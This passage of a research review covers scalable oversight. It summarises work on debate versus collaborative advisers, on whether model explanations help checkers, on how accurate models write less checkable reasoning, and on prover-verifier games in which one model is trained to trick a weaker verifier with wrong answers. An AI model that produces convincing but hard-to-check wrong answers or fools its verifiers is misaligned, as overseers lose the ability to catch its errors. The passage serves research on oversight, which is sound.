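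An adversarial format may not be best for a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With one pair of advisers, this beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger judges. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) argues that experiments designed around debate don't carry over to other methods. It proposes comparing methods by how much each favours telling the truth over deception.

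### Training models whose work is easier to check

Better models do not automatically produce work that is easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In a small study, 19 students judging answers to competition mathematics problems were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation.

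Zhu and colleagues used AI raters for larger tests. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less useful for checking answers, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. The researchers also followed one model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training, looking at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted before seeing an explanation. With the explanation, raters caught 71.7% of these errors at one stage of training, but only 60.2% after the model had been trained on preferences between responses. Rewriting the explanations in a different style didn't help raters, but comparing them with the model's other attempts at the same problem did, because inconsistencies between the attempts gave raters new information.

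In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found a similar pattern in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, gave two much smaller models the beginning of each, and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models (the correlation was −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

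Developers can instead train one model to convince a weaker verifier and another to trick that verifier with wrong answers. The verifier learns from both. This training can make the first model less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained this way solved 60% of school mathematics problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%.

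*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions easy to check, by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form that is easier to check without changing the answer. The solver and translator were based on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the verifier on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The solver got 57.0% of problems right on its own and 56.9% after translation, while a single model trained to do both got 22.3%. These figures measure whether translation preserves the answer. The translator also preserves wrong answers, so an overseer still needs the verifier to reject them. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but the paper did not test whether people found them easier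 to check.
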